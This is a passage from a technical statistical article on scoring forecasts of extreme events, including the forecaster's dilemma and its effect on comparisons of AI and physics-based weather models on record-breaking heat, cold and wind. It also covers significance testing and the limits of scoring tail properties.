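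| Censored likelihood above 1.64 | All | 0.164 | 0.204 | 2.205 |

Over all cases, the extremist ranks last by a wide margin. Over only the top 5 percent of observations, the extremist ranks first on all three ordinary scores, and the ideal forecast, which nobody with the same information could improve, looks mediocre. The two weighted scores also emphasize high values, but they use every case, and the extremist again ranks last.

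The top 5 percent of outcomes average 2.06. Only a third of the variance is predictable, so the ideal forecast averages a third of 2.06 in these cases, or 0.69, and is too low by 1.38 on average. The extremist overshoots by only 1.12, which explains the reversal under squared error. Adding any constant between 0 and 2.75 to the ideal forecast would lower its restricted error. The best constant, 1.38, would cut the expected restricted error from 2.17 to 0.28 but raise the error over all cases from 0.67 to 2.56.

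### Weighting the outcome changes the best forecast

The same thing happens with every proper score, as Gneiting and Ranjan showed. Suppose the statistician multiplies a proper score S₀ by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If the true density is g, the expected score of a forecast F is

∫ w(y) g(y) S₀(F, y) dy.

Let c be the integral of w(y)g(y), the weight times the true density. Dividing w(y)g(y) by c gives a new density, which puts more probability where the weight is high. The expected score is c times the expected value of S₀ when outcomes follow the new density. Because S₀ is proper, the best forecast is the new density. An honest forecaster, who reports g, does worse on average unless the weight is constant.

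A restricted score sets the weight to 1 for outcomes above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Averaging over the extreme cases instead of all cases multiplies every forecaster's score by the same number, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Under this score, the best forecast is the true distribution of outcomes given that they exceed the threshold. In the running example with a threshold of 30, this is 30 plus an exponential amount with mean 10. This forecast always gives a 100 percent chance of exceeding 30, although outcomes do so only 5 percent of the time. On the cases above 30, it has an expected CRPS of 5.0, while the true distribution of all outcomes has 25.5. Over all cases, it has 25.5 and the true distribution has 5.0.

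Scoring only the observed extremes doesn't even reliably favour forecasts with a heavy tail. On the cases above 30, the normal rival has an expected CRPS of 24.4, which is better (lower) than the true distribution's 25.5, although the rival understates the chance of exceeding every level from 23 upwards. When an outcome lies far above the forecast, the CRPS is roughly the distance from the forecast's mean to the outcome, minus half the average difference between two draws from the forecast. Both forecasts have a mean of 10, but two draws differ by 11.3 on average under the normal forecast and by 10 under the exponential. The rival scores better because its ordinary values are more spread out, which doesn't measure how heavy its tail is.

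The earlier test that Gneiting and Ranjan wanted to replace had this flaw because it multiplied the logarithmic score by a weight that depended on the outcome. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids it, because a forecaster who claims the outcome will certainly exceed 30 is penalized whenever the outcome is 5.

### Selecting by the forecast

Selecting cases by the forecast does not distort the evaluation. Whatever mean the ideal forecaster in the simulation predicts, the outcomes average that value, so an evaluator who looks only at the cases where that forecast exceeded 1 will find no bias. The extremist's forecast is too high by 2.5 on average in any group of cases selected by that forecast.

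Selecting cases by their outcome gives no such guarantee. When the outcome is 2, the ideal forecasts average 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, and the extremist's average 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. These cases alone don't show which forecaster is biased. Lerch and colleagues point out that there is no general theory of what forecasts should look like once the outcome is given.

Selecting cases by a model's own forecasts leaves out the extremes that the model missed, so an evaluator can check whether its warnings are trustworthy but not how many events it caught. The guarantee covers only information that the forecaster had. If the evaluator keeps the cases in which two models both predicted an extreme, the second model may have known something that the first did not, and the first model's forecast can then look too low even if it was ideal given its own information.

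The reward for exaggeration is small when outcomes are easy to predict. In the simulation, adding a constant to the ideal forecast lowers its restricted squared error only if the constant is less than 4.13 times the unpredictable share of the variance. The limit is 2.75 when that share is 2/3 and 0.41 when it is 1/10. In the second case, the extremist forecast, which adds 2.5, does far worse than the ideal forecast even on the extreme cases. Lerch and colleagues found the same pattern with the CRPS and the logarithmic score. A restricted score is therefore less misleading for forecasts of tomorrow's temperature than for forecasts of next year's economy.

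### Growth and inflation in the United States

Lerch and colleagues tested the effect on real forecasts of quarterly US growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. They compared four models. Two were autoregressions, which predict a series from its own recent values, and two were vector autoregressions, which use growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate together. One model of each type had fixed parameters, and the other let the parameters and the size of the shocks drift over time.

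They counted a quarter as extreme if growth was below 0.1 percent or inflation was above 0.98 percent. Each condition held in about a tenth of the 106 quarters. The table gives the results for forecasts of inflation in the current quarter.

| Model | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, high inflation only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, fixed | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
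| Autoregression, drifting | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| Vector autoregression, fixed | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.027 |
| Vector autoregression, drifting | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

The fixed vector autoregression ranks last over all quarters but first over the high-inflation quarters. The threshold-weighted CRPS ranks the four models in the same order as the ordinary CRPS. For growth, the restricted scores favour the fixed autoregression, while the drifting one is best over all quarters.

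The restricted scores also made all four models seem better at predicting high inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter. For the fixed autoregression, the restricted CRPS was 0.157 four quarters ahead and 0.214 for the current quarter (lower is better). Forecasts should not be more accurate for next year than for this quarter, and they were not when all quarters were scored.

Each restricted average rests on only about 11 quarters, so chance could account for some of these differences. But Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in 2010 when they studied a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists, as Lerch and colleagues recount. The economists who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall, so journalists who celebrate whoever predicted the last crash may be picking out poor forecasters.

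### AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

The same question is now central to a dispute about weather models. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each AI model also gives a single forecast, and all three learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. HRES is computed by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere.

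A record here is a value beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, counting each place and time separately. Over all cases in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller root-mean-square errors than HRES. On the records alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The result was the same in 2018.

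The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and the errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES showed much less of this. The AI models also forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They attribute this to the models' design, since a network trained only on past weather has no physical laws to guide it beyond that weather. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

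Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and discuss it in their methods. They say that nobody should use the restricted error as the only criterion, and they give three further reasons to trust the result:

- All the models had errors of similar size over all cases, so none of them seemed to be exaggerating on purpose.
- HRES also won a comparison that counts false alarms. For any given share of records caught, a larger share of its record forecasts came true.
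- HRES still had smaller errors than an operational version of GraphCast in the cases where both had forecast a record, a selection that doesn't use the outcome.

The similar errors over all cases are weak evidence, because a score restricted to observed extremes can favour a model that nobody designed to exaggerate. The other two checks are better evidence, but their reliability depends on the data used as the truth.

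### What an ideal forecast of the mean would do

Developers usually train single-forecast AI models to minimise squared error, so the models predict the mean of the possible outcomes. *Beyond the record*, an October 2026 reply by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, proves that even an ideal forecast of the mean would be too low for events selected because they were extreme.

1. Fix what the forecaster knows, and let μ be the true mean of the outcome given that knowledge. Over all possible outcomes the forecast μ has an average error of zero.
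2. Split the possible outcomes into those above a threshold and the rest. The mean μ is a weighted average of the means of the two groups, so the group above the threshold has a mean higher than μ.
3. If the evaluator keeps only that group, the forecast is too low on average, although it hasn't changed.
4. Raising the threshold removes the lowest outcomes from the group. This can't lower the group's mean, so the shortfall grows or stays the same.

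Suppose tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with mean 36 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the record is 38 °C. The ideal forecast of the mean is 36 °C.

| Outcomes kept | Their average | Shortfall of the ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above 38 °C | 39.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Above 40 °C | 40.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 42.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly, as it did for the AI models, and the example has no cap. The same explanation applies to the shortage of forecast records. A forecast of 36 °C isn't a record, although 16 percent of the outcomes in this situation would be.

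HRES follows one possible course of the weather, which may be hotter or cooler than the average of all possible courses. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found that, when a heat record occurred, HRES was above the mean of the European Centre's ensemble more than 80 percent of the time. HRES therefore has a smaller error on the records than the ensemble mean, although the ensemble contains more information.

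So the growing underprediction is not evidence of a cap. It doesn't rule one out either, because the real curves mix many places and dates, and the proof applies only when the forecaster's knowledge is fixed. The proof also doesn't undermine Zhang and colleagues' practical point that anyone who reads a single AI forecast as the worst that could happen will underestimate most records.

For single forecasts, Taggart's weighted squared error would keep the emphasis on extremes without selecting cases by their outcome. Biegert and colleagues object that this arguably favours AI models trained to predict the mean over a physical model not trained that way, so they converted each single forecast into a distribution before scoring it. In their comparison, the physical model, HRES, generally trailed GraphCast and FuXi even at record thresholds.

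### Scoring ensembles over all cases

AI models that produce an ensemble allow a more direct test, because they forecast a distribution, which can be evaluated with a proper score without any conversion. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, since they are trained on the same historical data. Physics World (2026) reported that the researchers had begun testing this.

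Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble of 50 runs. ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 had 64 members each, and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, had 32. The test covered temperature and wind over land outside Antarctica, twice a day from 11 January to the end of 2022, at lead times of 2, 5, 7 and 10 days. The record for each place and month was the most extreme value in ERA5 between 1979 and 2021. The researchers then raised the threshold beyond the record in steps, measured in standard deviations of that month's most extreme value at that place over the 43 years.

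At each threshold they computed fair versions of the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS over all cases, so both missed records and false alarms counted. The table gives the improvement in threshold-weighted CRPS over the European ensemble, from the weakest to the strongest AI model.

| Threshold | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, at the record | 18 to 34% | 2 to 10% |
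| Heat, two units beyond the record | 55 to 62% | 26 to 46% |
| Cold, at the record | 34 to 41% | 9 to 17% |

For heat, the AI models' advantage grew as the threshold moved beyond the record, the opposite of what a cap would produce. For cold, in forecasts two days ahead, their advantage shrank at deeper thresholds for three of the four models but stayed at 20 percent or more. Ten days ahead, U-Cast was 4 percent worse than the European ensemble at the deepest cold threshold.

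The results for wind were less consistent. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were 16 to 19 percent better at the record, but GenCast-mini was 29 percent worse and remained behind at every lead time. Ten days ahead and two units beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were both about 5 percent worse than the European ensemble. WeatherNext 2 assigned such winds a probability more than five times their observed frequency, and its Brier score was 21 percent worse. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at every depth and lead time.

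There is little evidence at the most extreme thresholds. In 2022, only 28 cases of heat, 203 of cold and 200 of wind went more than two units beyond the record, and neighbouring places often shared the same event.

The study also contains a real example of the forecaster's dilemma. Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a threshold-weighted CRPS for heat records 21 percent better than the European ensemble's, but its ordinary CRPS was 3 percent worse in the cases where a record was broken. For heat two units beyond the record, it was 61 percent better over all cases and 18 percent worse in the 28 cases where such heat occurred. The European ensemble gave heat that extreme about eight times the probability that its frequency justified. It therefore scored well when the heat occurred, and the restricted score ignored the cases when it didn't.

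Van Velthoven and colleagues split each score into the part from record cases and the part from all others to find where the gains came from. About 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's gain at the heat record came from cases without a record. Giving little probability to records that don't happen is a different skill from predicting the ones that do, and a reader who sees only the 21 percent could confuse them. For cold two units beyond the record, the gain came from the record cases, where WeatherNext 2's average penalty was about half the European ensemble's.

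Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found the same problem with a different measure, the share of heat records that lay above every member of the ensemble. The European ensemble missed 39 to 45 percent of records, depending on the lead time, while WeatherNext 2, an AI model, missed 9 to 17 percent. A statistically corrected version of the European ensemble missed 9 to 16 percent and so appeared to match WeatherNext 2. But it missed so few partly because it predicted too many. Records occurred only 0.72 times as often as it forecast. The Brier score counts false alarms, and three days ahead, compared with the uncorrected ensemble, it was 14 percent better for the corrected version and 24 percent better for WeatherNext 2.

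AI models can still score worse than physics-based models when all cases are scored. Loveday and Hertneky compared a version of GraphCast with HRRR, a physics-based model with a 3 km grid, on 32 months of rainfall at weather stations in the United States. They treated the forecasts at neighbouring grid points as an ensemble and scored them with the threshold-weighted CRPS, setting the thresholds at the 0.99 and 0.999 quantiles of each place's six-hour rainfall. When the neighbourhoods were about the same size, HRRR predicted extreme rain better, but only at short lead times.

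### Rankings that change with the reference data

Nobody measures the weather at every point on a global grid, so evaluators use a reconstruction as a stand-in for the truth. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues judged the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against the European Centre's analysis, the estimate of the current weather from which HRES starts. This standard practice is meant to avoid penalising a model for differences between the two data sets. But Zhang and colleagues note that when ERA5 showed a heat or cold record, the HRES analysis tended to be slightly less extreme, so HRES had a milder target in those cases.

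Van Velthoven and colleagues re-evaluated the single forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid, with records from ERA5 for 1979 to 2019, and judged every model against the same data. The table gives root-mean-square errors for forecasts two days ahead. For each variable, the two columns cover the same cases and differ only in the reference used to measure the error.

| Model | Heat records, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat records, against HRES analysis (°C) | Wind records, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind records, against HRES analysis (m/s) |
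|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat and cold records, HRES ranks worst when scored against ERA5 and best when scored against its own analysis. For wind records, HRES ranks best against both, and it stayed best at longer lead times and when the records were selected using the HRES analysis. Zhang and colleagues' finding on observed wind records is therefore more robust than their finding on heat, although it still comes from cases selected by their outcome.

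The results of Zhang and colleagues' two better checks also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. One check counts false alarms. Measured against ERA5, 74 percent of the heat records GraphCast forecast came true, compared with 35 percent for HRES. GraphCast also caught more of the records, 34 percent compared with 25 percent. Measured against the HRES analysis, HRES caught 68 percent and GraphCast 40 percent, and slightly more of HRES's forecasts came true. The other check covers only cases where both models forecast a heat record. GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 °C versus 1.31 °C), and HRES had the smaller error against its own analysis (0.90 °C versus 1.09 °C).

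Zhang and colleagues also judged HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against a common reference, the HRES analysis, using records identified in that analysis, and HRES won again. This comparison is fairer than their main one, but for heat, using the HRES analysis as the reference probably helped HRES.

The reference matters most when forecast errors are small, because the disagreement between the two data sets is then a large part of the measured error. This may explain part of HRES's lead in the first few days, when Zhang and colleagues found it was largest.

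Ensembles have the same problem. When Van Velthoven and colleagues judged the 2022 ensembles against the HRES analysis, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS for temperature two days ahead was 31 percent better than the European ensemble's, while the other three AI models' scores were 43 to 61 percent worse. WeatherNext 2 was fine-tuned on the HRES analysis and starts its forecasts from it, while the other three use ERA5. At the heat record, those three also generally fell behind the European ensemble on the threshold-weighted CRPS, though most regained the lead at deeper thresholds.

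Even the list of records depends on the data set. ERA5 had 5,129 cases of record heat and 2,971 of record wind in this sample, while the HRES analysis had 3,514 and 5,838. Both counts use thresholds from ERA5 because no comparable history of the HRES analysis exists, so a difference in typical values between the two data sets has the same effect as raising or lowering the record.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast with the European ensemble on heat in 2022, using a finer grid. Against the HRES analysis, the AI models had better Brier scores for records at every lead time, by 24 and 21 percent three days ahead. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the European ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC. Because the results depended on the reconstruction, the team also scored the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather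 stations, defining records from each station's own history. The AI models again scored better, by 10 and 7 percent three days ahead and by 19 and 16 percent three and a half days ahead. The stations are not fully independent evidence, because both reconstructions use their readings, but the developers had not trained either AI model directly on them.

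## How far into the tail a comparison can reach

Even a proper score computed over every case is only an average over one test set. A forecast can have a better average because of a few storms, and this kind of luck matters more as the event gets rarer.

### Testing a difference in average score

In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed what is now the usual test for comparing two forecasts. It uses the difference between the forecasts' scores in each case, which reduces the influence of cases that were hard for both.

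1. For each case, subtract forecast A's score from forecast B's.
2. Average these differences over the n cases to get d.
3. Estimate their standard deviation, s.
4. Compute the test statistic √n × d/s.

If the two forecasts have the same expected score and n is large, the statistic roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so values beyond ±1.96 occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. For example, if B's score is worse by 0.02 on average over 2,500 cases and the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the statistic is 2, which narrowly favours A.

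Step 3 assumes that the score differences are independent. Differences on successive days rarely are, because a heat wave can last a week and a model that underestimates it on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. Suppose the correlation between differences is 0.5 for neighbouring days and halves with each further day. The variance of the average is then three times what the formula gives, so an average over 900 days is only as precise as one over about 300 independent days.

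Statisticians correct for this by adding the covariances between nearby days to the variance. *Forecaster's Dilemma* describes two versions. Gneiting and Ranjan include covariances between days up to k − 1 steps apart for forecasts made k steps ahead, because the errors of ideal forecasts are unrelated beyond that distance. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk give the covariances weights that shrink with distance and stop at about the fourth root of n, or five days for 1,000 days of data. Their version tends to give smaller test statistics, especially in large samples.

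Both corrections deal only with time. Correlation between neighbouring sites can be a bigger problem, because one weather front can bring extreme rain to dozens of stations at once. If the score differences at m sites have an average correlation of c on the same day, they give as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)c) independent sites. With 300 stations and a correlation of only 0.1, that is fewer than 10. Treating all 300 as independent makes the test statistic about 5.6 times too large.

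The simplest remedy is to average the score differences over all sites for each day, then test the series of daily averages. Another is the block bootstrap, which builds many test sets by drawing runs of consecutive days at random, keeping all the sites of a day together. The spread of the score differences across these test sets shows how uncertain the comparison is. For yearly maxima, the natural block is a year.

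The New Zealand rainfall study by Wang and Shaby has 2,541 test values, from 33 withheld locations over 77 seasons. But the locations lie in two compact blocks, and if each block behaved like a single site, there would be only 154 independent values. The effective sample size is somewhere between 154 and 2,541.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* uses a block bootstrap and Diebold–Mariano tests. WeatherNext 2's 24 percent advantage over the European ensemble on records three days ahead has a 90 percent interval from 23 to 26 percent. The two AI models and the corrected European ensemble beat the raw ensemble significantly in all 420 combinations of model, score, threshold and lead time, after a correction for running many tests. All 420 results use the weather of 2022, so they are not independent. The HRES analysis has 795,818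 record-breaking cases for that year, but a single heat wave can supply thousands of them. The narrow interval therefore gives less assurance about other years than about 2022.

### What rarity costs

Suppose the true probability of exceeding a threshold is p, one forecast gives exactly p, and a rival gives r. The rival's Brier score is worse by (r − p)² on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 2|r − p|√(p(1 − p)). For the expected test statistic to reach 2, the number of independent cases must be

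n = 16p(1 − p)/(r − p)².

In the running example at a threshold of 50, p is 0.0067 and r is 0.00003, so n is about 2,400, and a test set of that size contains 16 exceedances on average. The same 16 exceedances apply to any rare event to which the rival gives almost no probability, because r is then negligible and n is about 16/p. Detecting the error of a rival that gave half the true probability would take 64 exceedances, and detecting a 10 percent error would take about 1,600.

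Even with 2,400 cases, the expected test statistic is 2, so the difference would be significant only about half the time. Raising this to 80 percent takes about twice as many cases.

With fewer cases, the wrong forecast often gets the better Brier score. If two forecasts each give a constant probability, the one closer to the observed frequency scores better. At a threshold of 50, the midpoint between the two forecasts is 0.0034, so in a test set of 300 cases the wrong forecast scores better if there is at most one exceedance, which happens 40 percent of the time. The wrong forecast scores better 10 percent of the time with 1,000 cases and 2 percent with 2,400.

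The quantile score has its own sample-size requirement. If the true quantile is t and the rival forecasts a lower quantile q, the difference between their scores depends on how far the outcome lies above q, counting no further than t. The table gives the number of independent cases needed for an expected statistic of 2 in the running example, with the true quantile as the Brier score's threshold.

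| Level | True quantile | Rival's quantile | Cases needed, Brier score | Cases needed, quantile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 29.96 | 26.45 | 1,040 | 2,160 |
| 0.99 | 46.05 | 33.26 | 1,630 | 590 |
| 0.999 | 69.08 | 40.90 | 16,000 | 610 |

The quantile score needs far fewer cases than the Brier score at the two higher levels, but the Brier score needs fewer at 0.95. At level 0.999, every outcome above the rival's prediction of 40.90 counts against the rival, and 1.7 percent of outcomes are that large. A set of 610 cases contains about 10 such outcomes on average, but fewer than one above 69.08.

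This advantage depends on the rival being badly wrong. If the rival's 0.999 quantile were 60, the quantile score would need about 14,000 cases to distinguish the two forecasts. These counts are rough because the test uses a normal approximation, which is crude when only a handful of outcomes are informative. The comparison is even less reliable when all the forecast quantiles lie above the largest test outcome, because the lowest forecast always scores best.

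### Does weighting the tail make a test more powerful?

A score for the whole distribution uses every case, so it can detect a false forecast with far fewer cases. In the running example, the logarithmic score needs 23 cases, compared with about 570 for the censored likelihood score above 30 and 740 for the threshold-weighted CRPS above 30.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 explains why the logarithmic score is hard to beat. Suppose a statistician must decide which of two fully specified distributions produced the data, and fixes how often the test may wrongly reject the first. The lemma shows that the most powerful test is the likelihood ratio test, which compares the probability densities that the two distributions gave to the data. The logarithm of this ratio is the sum of the differences in logarithmic score, so a Diebold–Mariano test based on that score is close to the best possible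 test when one of the forecasts is the truth. It falls slightly short because it has to estimate its cut-off from the data.

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch and colleagues repeated an experiment by Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk. The outcomes were standard normal, and the false forecast was a heavier-tailed Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance. The weighted scores covered only outcomes below a threshold. As the threshold moved further into the tail, the researchers enlarged the test set to keep the expected number of outcomes below the threshold at five.

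On test sets of the same size, the ordinary logarithmic score did at least as well as the weighted scores, and at the most extreme thresholds it was much more powerful in one-sided tests. The weighted scores seemed to become more powerful at extreme thresholds, but the test sets were also larger there. Tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the conditional likelihood score exceeded the theoretical limit on power at some moderate thresholds, but only because they rejected a true forecast more than the intended 5 percent of the time.

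### The advantage of a light tail

The lemma does not apply when both forecasts are wrong, so Lerch and colleagues designed a second experiment to favour the weighted scores. It used three distributions that were identical below zero. Above zero, one was normal, one had the heavy tail of a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and one was an equal mixture of the two. Each test set had 100 outcomes.

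When the true distribution was normal, the test compared the mixture with the heavy-tailed forecast. The mixture is closer to the truth, so it should score better. As the threshold rose, tests using the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score favored the mixture more often, so weighting appears to help.

The researchers then used the heavy-tailed distribution as the truth and compared the mixture, which should win again, with the normal forecast. But as the threshold rose, the mixture won less and less often under the weighted scores, and the normal forecast won more often under these two scores.

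This happens because, when no outcome passes the threshold, these scores depend only on how much probability each forecast put beyond it. The forecast with less probability there always scores better, even if the heavier tail is right. For example, outcomes from the true heavy-tailed distribution exceed a threshold of 4 with probability 0.008, so 44 percent of test sets of 100 outcomes have no exceedance. The apparent success in the first comparison may have the same cause, since the mixture also had the lighter tail.

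A significance test does not protect against this. In the running example, there is a 13 percent chance that none of 300 outcomes exceeds 50. When that happens, the rival's Brier score at 50 is better by the same tiny amount in every case. The estimated standard deviation of the differences is then zero, and the test statistic is infinite in favour of the false forecast. A study that compares forecasts at a high threshold should therefore also report how many outcomes exceeded it.

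Replacing the Diebold–Mariano test with a rank-based test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, makes the problem worse. At a threshold of 50, the rival has a slightly better Brier score in 99.3 percent of cases and a much worse one in the remaining 0.7 percent. A rank test gives too little weight to those rare large differences, so with enough data it would strongly favor the rival.

### Why tail scores are still useful

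A more powerful test is useful only if it tests what the user wants to know. In *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, Holzmann and Klar (2016) replied to Lerch and colleagues that someone who cares about one region wants to ignore a forecast's faults elsewhere. In the earlier experiments, the forecasts were either equally wrong in both tails or identical on the side given no weight, so focusing on one region could not help.

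To illustrate their point with the running example, suppose forecast A has the rival's shape up to 30 and the true distribution above it, and forecast B has the reverse. Both give the correct probability, 0.05, of exceeding 30, but B's probability of exceeding 50 is about 100 times too small.

| Expected score above that of the true distribution | Forecast A (right tail) | Forecast B (right centre) |
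|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 0.350 | 0.057 |
| Censored likelihood score above 30 | 0 | 0.057 |

B gets the better logarithmic score, and more data would only make that result more certain, but a flood engineer should use A. With the ordinary logarithmic score, just 23 cases are enough to reject the original rival, mainly because that forecast is so wrong about ordinary values, including the 16 percent probability it puts below zero.

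In one of Holzmann and Klar's simulations, the true distribution was normal, one forecast had a left tail that was too heavy, and the other had an equally heavy right tail. The ordinary scores did not separate the two forecasts, because their errors were mirror images. The weighted scores for positive values ranked the forecast with the heavy left tail higher, because it matched the true distribution above zero. Holzmann and Klar also proved that, among scores that depend only on the forecast inside the chosen region, the censored likelihood score gives the most powerful one-sided test for independent data.

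Their study of daily share returns from 2009 to 2016 shows the same effect. For Deutsche Bank, they compared two models of the day's return, one with a symmetric heavy-tailed distribution and one with a skewed version. The censored likelihood score favoured the skewed model for losses of more than 1 percent (a test statistic of 2.38, where positive values favour the skewed model) and tended to favour the symmetric model for gains (−1.93). These differences cancelled out in the logarithmic score, which showed no difference between the models (−0.39).

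Tail scores are worth using when a model can be good in the centre and poor in the tail, or the reverse. Tests based on them usually have less statistical power. In the study of US growth and inflation, the threshold-weighted CRPS generally gave larger p-values than the ordinary CRPS on the same 106 quarters.

### What no score can detect

More data would remove the problems described so far. But *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves two results about a limit that no amount of data removes.

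Their first result is that when a forecaster reports a single number describing the far tail, such as the shape parameter ξ (often called the tail index), no scoring function can have an expected penalty that is smallest only at the true value. The proof uses a mixture of two distributions. With a small probability λ, an outcome comes from a heavy-tailed distribution with shape 0.5, and otherwise it comes from an exponential distribution, which has shape 0. Far enough out, nearly all values come from the heavy-tailed distribution, so the mixture has shape 0.5 however small λ is.

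1. Suppose a suitable scoring function existed. If outcomes follow the exponential distribution, a report of 0 beats a report of 0.5 by some amount a.
2. If outcomes follow the heavy distribution, a report of 0.5 beats a report of 0 by some amount b.
3. Under the mixture, the expected penalty is the weighted average of the two cases, so a report of 0 beats a report of 0.5 by (1 − λ)a − λb. This is positive whenever λ is less than a/(a + b).
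4. But the mixture's true shape is 0.5, so a report of 0.5 should have won. The scoring function therefore cannot exist.

The same argument applies to the upper bound of a distribution and to a common measure of how strongly extremes at two places occur together. A statistician can score the variance through the means of Y and Y², but Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite list of such well-behaved quantities determines the tail index.

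The theorem assumes that the possible distributions include mixtures of this kind. A statistician who assumes that excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution can estimate ξ with the logarithmic score as usual. The generalized Pareto assumption then connects the observed excesses to the far tail.

Their second result concerns forecasts of a whole distribution, which do imply a tail index. Let G be the true distribution, F a distribution with a much heavier tail, and M the mixture that draws from F with probability λ and from G otherwise. Let S(P, Q) be the expected penalty of forecast P when outcomes follow Q.

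1. If outcomes follow M, then M is the true forecast, so under a proper score it does at least as well as G. Splitting the outcomes by their source gives (1 − λ)S(M, G) + λS(M, F) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, F).
2. If outcomes follow F, then M does no better than F, so S(M, F) is at least S(F, F).
3. Putting these together, S(M, G) − S(G, G) is at most λ/(1 − λ) times S(G, F) − S(F, F).
4. The last difference is a fixed number that doesn't depend on λ. As λ shrinks, the penalty for forecasting M instead of the truth shrinks to zero, but M keeps the heavy tail of F.

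In the running example, let F be a generalized Pareto distribution with scale 10 and shape 0.5, and let λ be 0.001.

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, truth | Chance of exceeding it, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00674 | 0.00681 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.000073 |
| 200 | 0.000000002 | 0.000008 |

The mixture's probability of exceeding 200 is about 4,000 times too large, and the factor grows at higher thresholds, but its expected CRPS is only 0.0000006 above the true distribution's 5.00. The logarithmic score is more sensitive, but its expected value is at most 0.001 worse, because the mixture's density is never less than 0.999 times the true density. The same problem affects every proper score with finite expected values, including the weighted ones. Allen and colleagues later showed in their paper on tail calibration that using several scores together does not solve it.

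The theorem does not apply to the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold or to the quantile at a fixed level. The Brier score at 50 is strictly proper for the probability of exceeding 50, so a forecast can come close to the best expected score only by coming close to the true probability. The mixture does come close, with a probability at 50 only 1 percent too high and a 0.99 quantile of 46.13 instead of 46.05, and its error lies further out in the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb similarly note that the tail index is usually only a tool for estimating a high quantile or the average loss beyond it, which are easier to score.

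For a flood engineer, the number of exceedances matters more than the theorem. A 100-year level can be scored in practice with enough stations. The Dutch 10,000-year sea level can be scored only in principle, because no test set contains enough floods that high, so any estimate of it depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

The warning also appears outside extreme value statistics. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) compare neural networks that predict distributions from tables of data. They note as a limitation of their study that predicted distributions with similar expected scores can have different tails.

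### Tail calibration

Another approach is to check one forecast against the outcomes instead of comparing two forecasts. Allen and colleagues propose calling a forecast's tail calibrated if the forecast gets both the occurrence and the severity of extremes right as the threshold rises towards the largest possible outcome. With a finite test set, a statistician checks this at several high thresholds.

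1. Add up the forecast probabilities of exceeding t over all cases, and divide the number of observed exceedances by this sum. This is the occurrence ratio. A value above 1 means that the forecast understated the chance of an exceedance.
2. For each exceedance y, compute (F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)). This is the probability that the forecast gave to an excess no larger than the observed one, once the threshold was passed. If the severity is right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1.
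3. To combine the two, count the exceedances whose value in step 2 is at most u, and divide by the sum from step 1. The result should be close to u for every u between 0 and 1.

In the running example, the rival's occurrence ratio is about 2.2 at a threshold of 30 and 213 at 50. Its severity is also wrong. In step 2, the true excesses over 30 get a median value of 0.84, when the median should be 0.5.

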